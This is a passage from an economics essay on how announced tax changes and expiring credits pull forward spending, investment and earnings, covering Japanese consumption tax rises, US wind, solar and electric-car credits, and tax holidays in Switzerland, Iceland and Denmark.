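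The figure is low partly because much household spending goes on services and perishables, which are hard to stockpile. Durables accounted for about three-quarters of the 2014 excess. If durables make up a tenth of consumption, a round number assumed for illustration, households brought forward about three weeks' worth of spending on them.

Other definitions give different amounts. Fujita compares consumption in the last quarter before each rise with the average for that fiscal year, and finds that it was ¥1.3 trillion higher in 1997 and ¥3.3 trillion higher in 2014. These are annual rates, so the extra spending within the quarter was a quarter of those amounts. The yearly average also includes the rush, which makes the difference smaller. *消費税引上げの異時点間代替効果と所得効果* (Cashin and Unayama, 2016) estimates that the average household spent an extra ¥30,231 in the three months before the 1997 rise.

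The Cabinet Office's *日本経済2019-2020* (2020) concluded from sales of particular goods that both the rush to buy before the 2019 tax rise and the drop afterwards were generally smaller than in 2014. Saito (2020), an economist at the private NLI Research Institute, also expected a smaller drop than in 2014.

### Why the 2019 rush was smaller

The tax rate rose by three percentage points in 2014 and by two in 2019. If early buying were proportional to the rise, the smaller increase alone would have made it a third lower in 2019 than in 2014.

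Another reason is that the government kept the old 8 per cent rate for food and drink other than alcohol and restaurant meals, so shoppers had no reason to stock up on these. In 2014 they had reportedly bought seasonings and drinks early.

The government also rewarded people who waited. Its 2019 budget set aside ¥530 billion for people who bought cars and homes after the rise, and ¥450 billion for shopping vouchers and points for customers who paid without cash, according to *消費税の駆け込みと反動(上編)* (Kumano 熊野, 2019). According to Daiwa Institute of Research (2018), mortgage tax relief would last thirteen years instead of ten for people who moved in between the tax rise and the end of 2020. The separate tax on buying a car would be one percentage point lower for a year, and the annual car tax would also fall. From April to September 2019, the government also reduced an existing tax break for low-emission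 cars, which made buying before the rise less attractive.

On a ¥2 million car, the two-point rise adds ¥40,000 in tax. If the purchase tax applied to the full price, the one-point cut would offset ¥20,000 of that, and the other changes would further reduce the gain from buying early.

The government had tried something similar for cars in 2014, with little success. More than half of the new cars sold in the year before that rise were already exempt from the purchase tax, so cutting its rate could not help their buyers, and the relief was small compared with the three-point increase. The measures in 2019 seem to have worked better. Consumption grew at an annual rate of only 1.4 per cent in the quarter before the rise, compared with 8.1 per cent in early 2014 (Kumano 2019, *駆け込み需要は小さかった*). But the points for cashless payment applied at small shops, which may be why people still hurried to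 the big electronics chains.

### How long the dips lasted

In 1997, spending on durable and storable goods returned to normal within a few months. Cashin does not rely on estimates for the months after July, because unusual weather and then a banking crisis in November also affected spending.

The 2014 dip was deeper. Consumption fell by 4.8 per cent from the January to March quarter to the April to June quarter. It had been 2.6 to 3.1 per cent above trend in the first quarter, so returning to trend would account for more than half of the fall. The rest of the fall took consumption below trend, by about 45 to 70 per cent of the excess that had built up since October. Even if that whole shortfall was due to people having bought early, their early purchases would have continued to reduce consumption after June, unless the deadline had caused purchases that people would never otherwise have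 made.

The government said the drop in spending that followed the early buying was easing in July and August, but consumption stayed weak for longer. The Cabinet Office estimated that the tax rise had lowered private spending by nearly ¥1 trillion over the six months to September, according to The Japan Times' *Tax hike may have lowered private spending by ¥1 trillion* (2015). That is far less than households had brought forward, so the estimate presumably leaves out most of the drop caused by early buying. Saito attributes the continued weakness mainly to lost purchasing power, since the tax had raised consumer prices by about 2 per cent and real incomes were slow to recover.

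He expected much less of this after the 2019 rise, because the food exemption and free preschool education limited its effect on consumer prices to about 0.4 per cent. Consumption still fell by 2.8 per cent in the last quarter of 2019, when a typhoon and a warm winter also reduced spending. Fujita (2020), in *個人消費の現状と今後の見通し*, thought that consumption would have started to recover in January to March 2020 without Covid-19. The pandemic kept people at home, so nobody can tell how long the dip would otherwise have lasted.

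## Wind farms and electric cars rushed to meet expiring US tax credits

Until 30 September 2025, Americans who bought a new electric car could get a federal tax credit of up to $7,500. The full credit cut the cost of a $50,000 car to $42,500, so a buyer who waited until 1 October paid almost 18 per cent more. A credit with a known expiry date therefore gives people the same reason to act early as an announced tax rise. The saving was far larger than the two or three percentage points of tax that Japanese households could avoid by buying durable goods early.

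Expiring credits also show what happens before a tax deadline when someone has to build something to qualify. An investor can sell shares in minutes, but a wind farm developer needs turbines, cranes and crews before it can earn a credit.

### Why a small saving can move so much equipment

*Temporary Investment Tax Incentives* (House and Shapiro, 2008) explains why companies might bring forward a lot of investment for a modest saving. Suppose a company plans to spend $1 million next year on a power line that will last fifty years, and the government offers a 5 per cent subsidy this year only. Installing the line six months early hardly changes its value, because nearly all of that value comes from decades of later use. Paying six months early costs about $10,000 in interest at 2 per cent a year, while the subsidy saves $50,000. The company therefore buys now, and every other company that expected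 to need a power line in the next few years does the same, so demand for early purchases at the subsidized price is almost unlimited.

Supply is what stops them. Manufacturers have to pay overtime, installation crews become scarce, and a company that installs a lot of equipment at once disrupts its own work. The cost of each extra line climbs until it cancels the subsidy, and then nobody gains by buying early. The cost before the subsidy must therefore rise by about 5 per cent, however easily producers can expand. Their ability to expand determines how much extra equipment companies install before that happens:

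percentage rise in investment ≈ supply elasticity × percentage subsidy.

The *supply elasticity* is the percentage by which output grows when its price rises by 1 per cent. A 5 per cent subsidy raises investment by about 5 per cent if the elasticity is 1, and by about 50 per cent if it is 10.

The argument holds only if the subsidy is short and the equipment lasts a long time. House and Shapiro tested this by solving their model exactly for a 1 per cent subsidy. The table shows their results converted into the rise in investment when the supply elasticity is 10.

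| Length of subsidy | Equipment losing 2% of its value a year | Equipment losing 25% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | +9.8% | +8.1% |
| One year | +9.5% | +6.7% |
| Three years | +8.7% | +4.4% |
| Permanent | +4.5% | +3.7% |

For long-lived equipment, a one-year subsidy has about twice the immediate effect of a permanent one. Companies have less reason to buy short-lived equipment early, because they will soon have to replace it.

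The model also predicts that when the subsidy ends, investment will return to its normal level rather than fall below it. Early purchases do replace later ones, but the later ones would have been spread over so many years that the loss in any single year is small. This holds only if the stock of existing equipment is much larger than one year's purchases.

### Temporary depreciation allowances, 2002 to 2004

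A company normally deducts the cost of new equipment from its taxable profit over several years. American laws of 2002 and 2003 introduced *bonus depreciation*, which let companies deduct 30 per cent, and later 50 per cent, of the cost at once if the equipment was in service by the end of 2004. The company deducts the same total either way, so it gains only by getting the tax saving sooner, and it gains most on equipment that it would otherwise deduct slowly. House and Shapiro calculated that the 50 per cent allowance was worth about 1.3 per cent of the price of a computer or a van, which companies deduct over five years, and about 4.8 per cent for telephone and electricity structures, which they deduct over twenty. Office buildings, which they deduct over 39 years, did not qualify.

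House and Shapiro used these differences to compare kinds of equipment. They used data from 1965 to 2000 to forecast quarterly investment in each of 36 kinds, then measured how far actual investment departed from the forecast. Investment rose most in the twenty-year and fifteen-year property that gained most from the allowance, while property just outside the limit showed no such rise. They estimate a supply elasticity between 6 and 14, which implies that the 4.8 per cent subsidy raised investment by roughly 29 to 67 per cent.

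They found no sign that prices rose, although costs must rise in their theory. Prices of these goods typically differed from the forecast by 10 to 20 per cent, so a 5 per cent rise would have been hard to detect. The companies buying the equipment may also have borne some of the extra cost as internal disruption, which price indexes don't record. Goolsbee's earlier work on longer-lasting investment credits found that prices rose by about 70 per cent of the subsidy.

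The data do not show clearly what happened when the allowance ended, so the prediction that investment returns to normal without a dip remains largely untested in this episode. A company starting a two-year project in 2004 was in most cases already too late to qualify, some large projects had an extra year, and a similar allowance for small businesses continued. In January 2004, 62 per cent of business economists surveyed expected Congress to extend the allowance, and that expectation would have weakened the rush to invest before it ended.

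A later study of more than 120,000 firms, Zwick and Mahon's *Tax Policy and Heterogeneous Investment Behavior*, found that bonus depreciation raised eligible investment relative to other investment by 10.4 per cent between 2001 and 2004, and by 16.9 per cent when the government used it again between 2008 and 2010. That supports the view that companies respond, but the timing of the benefit mattered in a way that fits less well with House and Shapiro's explanation. Firms responded strongly when the allowance brought them cash immediately, but not when the cash would come later. A company that weighed costs and savings over decades would have cared about both. Small firms also responded 95 per cent more than big ones, which suggests that a shortage of cash was part of the reason.

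### Wind farms race to finish in 2012

The production tax credit paid the owners of a new wind farm 2.2 cents for each kilowatt-hour it generated over ten years. To qualify, the farm had to be operating by 31 December 2012. Wind developers spent about $25 billion that year on some 13,100 megawatts (MW) of capacity, so a farm of 100 MW cost around $190 million. Assuming it ran at 35 per cent of capacity, the credit would bring in $6.7 million a year, or $67 million in total. Finishing three months early would cost about $2.4 million in interest at 5 per cent, so a developer could also spend a good deal on overtime and still gain from meeting the deadline.

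Many wind farms began operating just before a tax credit was due to expire at the end of 2012. The US Energy Information Administration counted 59 projects that started up in December, with 5,253 MW of capacity, or 42 per cent of the 12,620 MW completed that year (*Wind industry installs almost 5,300 MW of capacity in December*, 2013). The industry's trade association counted 8,380 MW in the last quarter, or 64 per cent of its total of 13,124 MW for the year, according to Evwind's *U.S. wind energy*.

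Completions then fell by more than 90 per cent in 2013. Developers added 1,087 MW that year, according to the Department of Energy report quoted in Evwind's *2013 Wind Energy Technologies Market Report* (2014). They added 4,854 MW in 2014, according to Berkeley Lab's *2014 Wind Technologies Market Report Highlights* (2015).

How much of this was pull-forward depends on what counts as a normal year. The three-year average is about 6,350 MW, which makes the 2012 excess almost thirteen months of normal activity. But the industry had been growing and had installed about 10,000 MW in 2009. If that was a normal year, the excess was less than four months of activity. Even the lower estimate is large for something as heavy as a wind farm, and the higher one exceeds the 1986 surge in American capital gains.

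House and Shapiro's prediction that investment returns to normal applies only when new investment is small relative to the existing stock. That condition did not hold before the slump of 2013, because the farms completed in 2012 made up more than a fifth of all American wind capacity at the end of that year. Developers may also have run out of projects that were close to completion.

Completions fell in 2013 for two reasons besides the rush to finish projects in 2012. Congress didn't renew the credit until New Year's Day 2013, so developers spent most of 2012 not knowing whether a farm finished after that year would qualify. Congress also changed the rule for qualifying, so developers no longer had any reason to hurry the last stages of a project. The EIA names both as causes of the drop.

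### From "finished" to "begun"

Under the new rule, a wind farm qualified if its developer began construction before the end of 2013. The developer could show this by carrying out physical work "of a significant nature" or by spending 5 per cent of the project's total cost. IRS guidance then gave developers a reason to finish by the end of 2015, because they could be sure of the credit if their farm was in service by then.

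The rush therefore shifted from finishing wind farms to starting them. Breaking Energy's *Desperately Seeking Stability* (2014) reports that developers finished very little in 2013 but had a record amount under construction by the end of the year. They finished less than 2,000 MW in the first three quarters of 2014, so about 60 per cent of that year's capacity must have arrived in the last quarter. They told the EIA that they planned to complete another 11,000 MW in 2015.

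Supply limited a rush much less under the 5 per cent test. A developer could protect a credit worth tens of millions of dollars on the $190 million wind farm by spending $9.5 million. The money needed to finish one farm in time under the old rule could qualify twenty under the new one. Turbine factories and construction crews no longer had to do a year's extra work before a single date, because most of the building could wait. Such a start is partly a paper shift, because the developer buys some equipment early but the purchase may have little effect on when the farm produces electricity.

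### The 2026 deadline for wind and solar

The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which President Trump signed on 4 July 2025, let wind and solar projects keep their tax credits if developers began construction by 4 July 2026. Projects that started later would have to be in service by the end of 2027 to qualify.

Rooftop systems take weeks to install, so they could easily meet the later date, but it was nearly useless for large solar farms. Just getting an agreement to connect to the grid takes three or four years from the first application, according to *Paper Anniversary* by Nieboer (2026), an analyst at the energy data company Enverus. Transformers can also take years to arrive. Developers of large projects therefore focused on starting construction, which gave them about four more years to finish.

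In August 2025 the Treasury tried to make it harder to qualify as having begun construction. It withdrew the 5 per cent test for all but small solar projects, which left physical work as the only route for the rest. *Navigating the OBBBA cliff for solar tax credits* (pv magazine, 2026) reports that developers believed digging foundations or driving the steel piles that hold up the panels would count, but clearing land and building access roads would not. Many aimed to drive 10 to 20 per cent of the piles so that an auditor could not dispute that work had begun. Factory work also counted if the developer had a binding contract for it. Tax lawyers were most comfortable with work on a project's main transformer, because the IRS had specifically accepted that.

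On 6 June 2026, four weeks before the deadline, a federal court struck down the notice. Nieboer writes that this restored the 5 per cent test. Lisa Casey of the engineering consultancy VDE Americas, interviewed in PV Tech's *US solar rush intensifies as ‘safe harbour’ deadline triggers procurement shift* (2026), thought the ruling helped only projects smaller than 1.5 MW. Nieboer's reading seems more likely, because the notice had already let solar projects of that size use the test. The ruling probably came too late to matter much. Acharya (2026), in *Solar, wind project impacts likely limited after court vacates IRS tax guidance*, expected it to have little effect, and Marshall (2026), in *5 questions answered as solar tax credits phase out*, reported that many large developers had planned ahead.

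Before the deadline, the research firm Wood Mackenzie estimated that developers had effectively locked in credits for more than 200 gigawatts (GW) of solar projects, nearly enough to double existing American solar capacity. The Spokesman-Review's *Trump clean energy tax credit cutoff drives project rush* reports this estimate and calls the data preliminary. Three days after the deadline, Nieboer gave a smaller figure of 133.8 GW of wind and solar under construction. Both figures could be right if developers had qualified many projects by buying equipment without yet building much.

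Developers will probably not complete every project they have secured, since many still had no buyer for their electricity. Securing a doubtful project can still make sense, because the credit is worth at least 30 per cent of the project's cost. Suppose a developer spends $5 million on a $100 million solar farm to protect a $30 million credit, and loses the $5 million if the farm is never built. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of completing the farm is better than about one in seven. The number of projects begun before a deadline is therefore a poor guide to how much developers will build.

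It is also a poor guide to how much construction the deadline brought forward. Soon after the law passed, Enverus estimated that 30 per cent of the solar projects waiting for a grid connection, and 57 per cent of onshore wind projects, would be profitable without any credit. Developers could have built those projects later at full cost, so starting one early only changes when it is built. The other projects needed the credit. If a developer builds one of them because it qualified in time, the deadline has added a project that would not otherwise have been built, and no later shortfall will offset it. Higher electricity prices reduce the number of projects that need the credit. With power becoming more expensive, one commercial solar developer told The Spokesman-Review that projects it starts in three years without the credit could be as profitable as those it starts now with it.

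Most of the physical work is still to come. Casey said developers had spent the first half of 2026 on design and equipment purchases, and expected construction to take over very quickly afterwards.

### Electric cars before and after 30 September 2025

Car buyers had less than three months between the law's signing and the credit's end. Under IRS guidance of August 2025, roughly equivalent to the 5 per cent test, a buyer who had signed a binding contract and paid at least a small deposit by 30 September could take delivery later and still claim the credit. Dealers sold 147,716 new electric cars in September 2025, 44 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Cox Automotive's *EV Market Monitor September 2025* (2025). An independent count by Argonne National Laboratory, reported in CleanTechnica's *US Plugin Vehicle Sales Dropped 27% Year Over Year In October* (2025), differs by fewer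 than a hundred cars. In October, sales fell by almost half, according to Cox Automotive's *EV Market Monitor October 2025* (2025).

The table extends the series with figures from Cox Automotive's *EV Market Monitor December 2025* and *EV Market Monitor January 2026* (2026). It also uses Cox figures reported in Kelley Blue Book's *New EV Sales Down 26.8% Since Last Year, Used Sales Up* (2026) and Nedelea's *Americans Bought More Used EVs In October. Fewer Of Them Were Teslas* (2026). Rounded figures are calculated from the percentage changes in these sources.

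| Month | New electric cars sold | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 147,716 | +44% |
| October 2025 | 74,835 | −30% |
| November 2025 | about 73,700 | – |
| December 2025 | 84,294 | −38% |
| January 2026 | 66,276 | −30% |
| February 2026 | about 70,100 | −27% |
| September 2026 | about 86,600 | −41% |
| October 2026 | 83,262 | +3% |

The 3 per cent rise in the last row implies that Cox has since revised its October 2025 figure up to about 81,000. Figures from other sources differ more, but all the sources show the same sudden drop. S&P Global Mobility counted only 56,072 new registrations in November 2025, according to Jalopnik's *November's EV Registrations Were Cut In Half*.

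The supply of cars probably limited the rush. By September, dealers had enough electric cars to last 47 days at the prevailing rate of sales, the lowest level in three years and less than half that of a year earlier. Sales that month were slightly lower than in August, although it was the last chance to qualify for the credit. Perhaps the keenest buyers had already bought, but some people may have been unable to find the car they wanted. In October the stock rose to 79 days' worth.

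By House and Shapiro's argument, prices should rise in such a rush. The average price rose by only 1.7 per cent in September, to $58,124, though the full credit was worth about 13 per cent of that price. This was perhaps partly because dealers met the extra demand from cars they already had, which is cheaper than making more. Wind developers could not do this because finished wind farms are not kept in stock, and an AI developer that needed a new data centre could not do it either.

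Carmakers then cut production. General Motors suspended a shift at a Tennessee plant, Volkswagen planned to stop making one electric model in the same state, and Mercedes-Benz paused four models, according to Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *Record monthly EV sales, breaking the two million mark* (2025). As with Japanese air conditioners, the deadline affected factories as well as when people bought.

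### Early purchases and lost sales

Electric car sales fell after September because some people had already bought the car they would otherwise have bought that winter, and others chose a petrol car or a hybrid because the credit was gone. Only the effect of the early purchases should fade.

Quarterly totals allow a rough separation. They come from Cox Automotive (2025), Cox Automotive's *Q4 2025 EV Sales Report Commentary* (2026), InsideEVs' *U.S. EV Sales Rebound To Their Highest Level* (2026) and AutoSpies' *The Tesla Numbers Are In* (2026). The two totals rounded to the nearest 500 are again calculated from percentage changes.

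| Quarter | New electric cars sold |
|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | about 311,500 |
| July–September 2025 | 438,487 |
| October–December 2025 | 234,000 |
| January–March 2026 | about 216,500 |
| April–June 2026 | 247,226 |
| July–September 2026 | 262,649 |

If sales would otherwise have stayed at their April to June 2025 level, people bought about 127,000 extra electric cars before the deadline, or 1.2 months of normal sales. If the normal level is instead the roughly 338,000 sold from July to September 2024, the excess was about 100,000, or a little under one month.

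The size of the shortfall also depends on how many electric cars people would buy without a credit if nobody had bought early. Sales in the middle of 2026 are the best available guide to that number. If it is 247,000 a quarter, sales over the winter after the credit ended fell short by about 44,000 cars in total. If it is 263,000, the shortfall lasted until June and came to about 90,000. On these assumptions, between a third and seven-tenths of the 127,000 extra cars were early purchases that lower sales had offset by the middle of 2026. The remaining buyers had either brought forward purchases from later dates or would never have bought an electric car without the credit.

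The lasting loss is easier to see. Electric car sales averaged about 255,000 a quarter in the middle two quarters of 2026, 18 per cent below the quarter before the rush. But other things had changed besides the credit. Congress and the administration had abandoned fuel-economy rules that pushed carmakers to sell electric cars, and that would have reduced sales. Petrol also cost well over $4 a gallon by the summer of 2026, new models had arrived, and some carmakers had cut prices to replace part of the credit, all of which would have increased sales.

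Market shares suggest a smaller loss. Battery-electric cars made up 7 per cent of new cars sold in the first half of 2025, 12 per cent in September 2025 and 6 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to the EIA's *Hybrid sales rise while battery electric sales remain lower* (2026). The share halved from September's record, but comparing the first half of 2026 with the same months a year earlier, before the rush, suggests the credit was responsible for closer to a seventh of electric-car sales.

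## How much people move their work when tax rates are temporarily low

Most people in the earlier cases changed when they sold, bought or received something. It is harder to find out whether people also work more while their tax rate is low, because governments rarely cut the tax on wages for a short, known period. Switzerland and Iceland did so as a side effect of modernizing their tax systems. Denmark announced a lasting cut in its top rates ten months ahead, which gave high earners a reason to put off both work and pay.

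Economists summarize the response with the *Frisch elasticity*, the percentage by which people work more when their after-tax wage is temporarily 1 per cent higher. Many business-cycle models need a value above one to explain why employment falls so much in recessions.

### Switzerland's untaxed years

Until around 2000, most Swiss residents paid income tax on what they had earned in the two previous years. In the canton of Thurgau, tax bills for 1997 and 1998 depended on income in 1995 and 1996. In 1999, the canton began to tax current-year income instead. Residents paid tax every year, but no bill covered what they earned in 1997 and 1998, so anyone who earned an extra 1,000 francs in those two years kept all of it.

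Cantons made this change at different times. Two had their tax holiday in 1997-98, most in 1999-2000 and three in 2001-02. *Intertemporal Labor Supply Substitution?* (Martinez, Saez and Siegenthaler, 2018) uses cantons that were taxing income normally to estimate how earnings in the others would have developed without a holiday. In Zurich and a few other cantons, the holiday from local taxes, which make up most of Swiss income tax, lasted only one year. The data are social security earnings records from 1990 to 2010 for nearly the whole population, matched to censuses.

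The amount of notice residents had varied by canton. Federal laws of 1990 had encouraged the change, but each canton chose its own date. Zurich's voters approved the change in June 1997, six months before their tax-free year began. Thurgau decided in the same month, when its first tax-free year was already half over. Most other cantons decided during 1999, so their residents had official confirmation before the second tax-free year began.

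The tax holiday raised the share of extra earnings that people kept by about 25 to 30 per cent. With an elasticity of one, wages would have risen by the same percentage. The overall elasticity for employees was 0.025, which implies a rise of less than 1 per cent, or about five days' pay over a two-year holiday. The holiday had no detectable effect on how many people had a job. However, people who started work permanently during the holiday still paid tax on that income, so only those who took a job for less than two years could get the full exemption.

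The response was larger among people with high wages, and larger still among self-employed men.

| Group, by earnings in 1994–96 | Elasticity, men | Elasticity, women |
|---|---|---|
| Employees, 25,000–100,000 francs | 0.03 | 0.02 or less |
| Employees, 100,000–200,000 francs | 0.04 | 0.02 or less |
| Employees, above 200,000 francs | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Self-employed | 0.24 | 0.07 |

Martinez and colleagues think that most of this was tax avoidance. Self-employed men responded more than three times as strongly as self-employed women, whereas studies of labour supply usually find that women respond more. Self-employment income also dipped slightly before and after the holiday, as it would if people had moved some of it into the untaxed years. In a separate survey of employers, hours did not change. The share of employees with a bonus above 5,000 francs rose by almost 10 per cent, although that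 result is only marginally significant. The shift might have been larger if the cantons had not continued to tax one-off payments. They exempted a bonus only if it was in the employee's contract and she had also received one in earlier or later years.

The evidence on hours is incomplete, though, because the survey records only contracted hours for staff on monthly salaries and would miss any overtime they worked. Elasticities were higher in occupations where overtime is common, and Martinez and colleagues accept that part of the response may have been real work.

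### Iceland's tax-free year

Iceland made the same kind of change all at once. On 6 December 1986 the finance minister announced that from 1988 the government would tax income as people earned it. Taxes paid in 1987 would still depend on income in 1986, so wages earned in 1987 would go untaxed. People had less than four weeks' notice before the tax-free year began, but they had all twelve months of it to act. The tax authorities sent leaflets about the tax-free year, and politicians and union leaders presented it as an opportunity to earn more.

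*Iceland's Natural Experiment in Supply-Side Economics* (Bianchi, Gudmundsson and Zoega, 2000) followed a random sample of 9,274 people. It compared the weeks they worked in 1987 with the average for 1986 and 1988, and found an increase of 6.7 per cent after correcting for people who started work in 1988. But the whole country had its tax holiday in the same year, so there was no group paying tax as usual to compare them with. It was also a boom year, and many Icelanders would have worked more even if they had paid tax as usual. The economy grew by 8.5 per cent, real hourly wages for blue-collar workers rose by 18 per cent, and only 0.5 per cent of the workforce was unemployed.

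To separate the tax holiday's effect from the boom's, Sigurdsson (2022), in *Labor Supply Responses and Adjustment Frictions*, compared Icelanders who gained different amounts from the holiday. Before it, a worker in the top tax bracket paid about 49 per cent on an extra króna of earnings, and one in the bottom bracket about 10 per cent. If the holiday made people work more, earnings should have risen faster in the higher brackets. He used pay slips for every job in the country, which he digitized back to 1981. Earnings in the higher and lower brackets moved in parallel before 1987, and then rose faster in the higher brackets.

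The published version of Sigurdsson (2025) estimates an earnings elasticity of 0.4 for people who already had jobs. The tax holiday raised the share of extra earnings that Icelanders kept by about 20 per cent on average, so this implies that they earned about 8 per cent more, or roughly one month's extra pay over the year. The elasticity of employment was 0.09. The rise in employment came from people under 25 and people close to retirement, and the working paper finds no effect between the ages of 25 and 60, which is consistent with the Swiss results.

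Sigurdsson argues that most of the extra earnings came from extra work. About 30 per cent came from more weeks of work, as people gave up holidays, moved from part-time to full-time jobs or took second jobs. He attributes the other 70 per cent to overtime and greater effort, which he infers from pay because the pay slips do not record overtime. Bonuses, commissions and gifts, which would be the easiest payments to move between years, made up less than 1 per cent of the increase. Sick leave fell from 2.4 to 1.6 per cent of paid hours. The elasticity was also lowest in the top bracket, the reverse of the Swiss pattern. It should have been highest there if well-paid people had mainly been moving income between years.

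Some employers may still have paid December 1986 salaries in January, which annual pay slips would not show. The size of the response is also disputed. According to Martinez and colleagues, a 2019 study by Arnaldur Stefansson used a similar comparison and found an elasticity of only 0.07 for people already in work. If that is right, the Icelandic response was much closer to the Swiss one.

### Danish salaries that arrived in January

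The Danish government proposed a tax reform on 1 March 2009. Parliament passed it on 28 May, and it took effect on 1 January 2010. The top tax rate on wages fell from 63 to 56 per cent, which affected about a quarter of full-time employees. A high earner who received 10,000 kroner of her 2009 salary in January 2010 instead of December saved about 700 kroner in tax. She could do this if her employer agreed, because Danish law let employers pay wages up to six months after the work and the tax depended on the date of payment.

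An employee who delays her December 2009 salary until January seems, in annual figures, to have worked less in 2009 and more in 2010. Monthly figures reveal the delay because her pay is missing in December, doubled in January and normal in the other months. Kreiner, Leth-Petersen and Skov (2016), in *Tax Reforms and Intertemporal Shifting of Wage Income*, could detect such delays because Danish employers had reported every employee's pay monthly since January 2008. They compared about 219,000 private-sector employees who earned more than 35,000 kroner a month with about 109,000 who earned slightly less and had almost nothing to gain from waiting.

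Average pay in the higher-paid group was nearly 10 per cent above normal in January 2010 and correspondingly lower in November and December 2009. This pattern did not appear in the lower-paid group or in other months. For the top 1 per cent of earners, the shift was close to 30 per cent of a month's pay.

To find out how many people had moved pay, Kreiner and colleagues looked for those whose pay was at least half a month's wages below its 2008 level in one month and at least that much above it in the next. Some people's pay jumps like this in any year, so the researchers used the other months to measure how often it happens by chance. Fewer than 5 per cent of those who stood to gain had moved pay. For so few people to produce the average shift, each must have moved around two months' pay or more, which would be hard to do by changing when they worked.

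A simple comparison of annual earnings before and after the reform gives an elasticity of 0.1, and 0.25 for the top 1 per cent. When Kreiner and colleagues left out December and January, the elasticity fell to almost zero at every level of earnings.

By a rough calculation, moving a tenth of a month's pay from 2009 to 2010 would account for the whole of the original estimate. That is about 0.8 per cent of a year's pay, so moving it lowers 2009 earnings by 0.8 per cent and raises 2010 earnings by the same amount, and earnings seem to grow by an extra 1.7 per cent. The share kept after tax rose by 18 per cent for the higher-paid group and by 2 per cent for the comparison group, a difference of 16 points. Dividing 1.7 by 16 gives the original estimate of about 0.1.

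The Danish result is weaker evidence than the other two of how people respond to a temporarily low rate, because the cut was meant to last. High earners did not noticeably increase their work in the first year, but they may have needed longer to change jobs or hours.

### Why so few people responded

Lack of awareness is part of the explanation. Kreiner and colleagues surveyed a random group of Danish employees by telephone and found that only one in five of those who stood to gain knew both about the tax saving and that it was legal to delay pay. In Switzerland, most of the response came from the last three cantons to have a tax holiday, whose residents had already seen the rest of the country go through one. But fewer than one in ten of the informed Danes moved any pay. Norway also had a tax holiday when it changed tax systems. In survey data from the time, which Sigurdsson studied in *The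 Norwegian tax holiday* (2024), four-fifths of adults knew about the holiday, but only one-fifth worked more.

In Denmark, employers probably mattered more. Employees could not delay their salaries without their employer's help, and almost nobody in the public sector delayed theirs. Delays were more common in small private firms than in large ones, and much more common among a firm's five best-paid people. Kreiner and colleagues suggest that some employers feared bad publicity. Employees with little in the bank were also less likely to delay their pay.

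Fixed hours also make it harder for people to work more when they want to. Most Norwegians who did not respond seem to have been unable to adjust their working hours or their time outside work. In Iceland, the response was strongest in jobs with flexible hours, and people whose main job was inflexible took second jobs. In many careers, working harder also does not raise pay straight away, according to a VoxEU article on the Swiss study. A lawyer who hopes to become a partner in five years gains little by working harder during a tax holiday that ends next year.

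Sigurdsson thinks this also explains most of the difference between Iceland and Switzerland. Hours per worker vary more than twice as much over the business cycle in Iceland, and workers move between jobs more than three times as often. Norway's labour market is between the two in flexibility, and its elasticity, about 0.14, was also between theirs. That pattern fits his explanation, but it would also appear if Icelanders were more willing to vary their hours.

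Martinez and colleagues point out that the World Economic Forum rates the Swiss labour market as very flexible. They suggest that Icelanders responded more than the Swiss because of how their governments presented the tax holidays. The Icelandic government encouraged people to use the tax-free year to earn more, while the Swiss cantons described theirs as a technical reform and discouraged people from exploiting it. Iceland's economic boom may also have contributed, since employers were short of workers. But the boom alone can't explain the difference, because most Swiss cantons also had their tax holiday during a boom, and their residents hardly responded.

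The self-employed face few of these obstacles. They set their own hours and often decide when to send an invoice, so their income may rise because they worked more or because they changed when they billed. In Switzerland, their income dipped on either side of the holiday, which suggests that they moved some of it into the holiday. Bianchi and colleagues think self-employed Icelanders quite likely did the same. But Sigurdsson found that the self-employed in Iceland increased their working time by more than employees did, so at least some of their extra income probably came from extra work.

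### Iceland and the claim that real activity moves least

The Swiss and Danish results fit Slemrod's ranking of responses to taxes, in which timing responds most and real activity least. Swiss bonuses seem to have responded even though recorded hours did not, and the whole Danish response disappears if you leave out the months around New Year.

If Sigurdsson's estimate is right, ordinary employees in Iceland did about a month's worth of extra work in a year, even though they had little notice. That is still a weaker response than when people retimed income or sales. His elasticity of 0.4 compares with 1.16 for the total income of the top 1 per cent of Americans in 2012, where most of the response was retiming, and with around 10 for American capital gains in 1986. Real activity therefore still responds less than timing does, but that doesn't mean it hardly moves.

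Icelanders do not seem to have worked less in later years to make up for the extra work. The employment rate, measured in weeks worked, fell back to its earlier level in 1988 but not below it. Among the people Sigurdsson followed, those in the higher brackets worked no fewer weeks relative to the bottom bracket after 1987 than they had before. Someone who gives up a holiday to work can still do her usual work the following year, whereas an employee who receives her salary early will not receive it again later.

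## What the tax cases have in common and where they differ

Icelanders earned up to a month's extra pay in a year when they paid no tax on it. American investors realized nearly eleven months' worth of extra capital gains in 1986, while Japanese households brought forward only three or four days' worth of spending in 2014. The table compares these cases with the others. The figures in months, and some of the percentages, come from simple arithmetic on published amounts. A range means sources disagree or the estimate depends on the counterfactual. "Points" are percentage points of tax.

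| Case | Notice | Saving | Amount moved | Months of normal activity | When it moved | How much unwound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US asset sales, 1986 | 10 weeks to 6 months | 8 points | $114–166bn | 6½–13 | Perhaps half in December | 17–60% in a year |
| US stock options, 1992 | 8 weeks from election | 8.6 points | 2–12% of a year's income | 0.2–1.4 | Last 8 weeks | Most, in a year |
| US special dividends, 2010 | Date in law, rise uncertain | Up to 24.6 points | 39 extra announcements | 0.8 | October and November | No rise came |
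| US special dividends, 2012 | 8 weeks from election | 8.8 points (28.4 feared) | 473 extra announcements | Nearly 10 | 64% in December | Not known |
| US top 1% incomes, 2012 | 8 weeks from election | 6.5–9.5 points | 11% of a year's income | 1.3 | Mostly last 8 weeks | 45% in a year, 88% in three |
| British top incomes, 2009-10 | Nearly a year | 10 points | £10–18bn | 1–2 | Early pay at end of tax year | 45–70% in a year |
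| British dividends, 2015-16 | Nearly 9 months | 7.5 points | £10.7bn | Not known | Not known | 80% in a year (forecast) |
| British capital gains, 2024-25 | Mostly rumours | 4–8 points | £33–57bn, not all early selling | 4–10 | Not known | Too early to tell |
| Japanese spending, 1997 | 3–4 months | 2 points | ¥2tn | 0.1 | February and March | Durables normal within months |
| Japanese spending, 2014 | 6 months | 3 points | ¥2.5–3tn | 0.1 | Mostly last quarter | 45–70% in a quarter |
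| Japanese spending, 2019 | Years, with delays | 2 points, less subsidies | Less than in 2014 | Not known | Electronics in September | Pandemic hid it |
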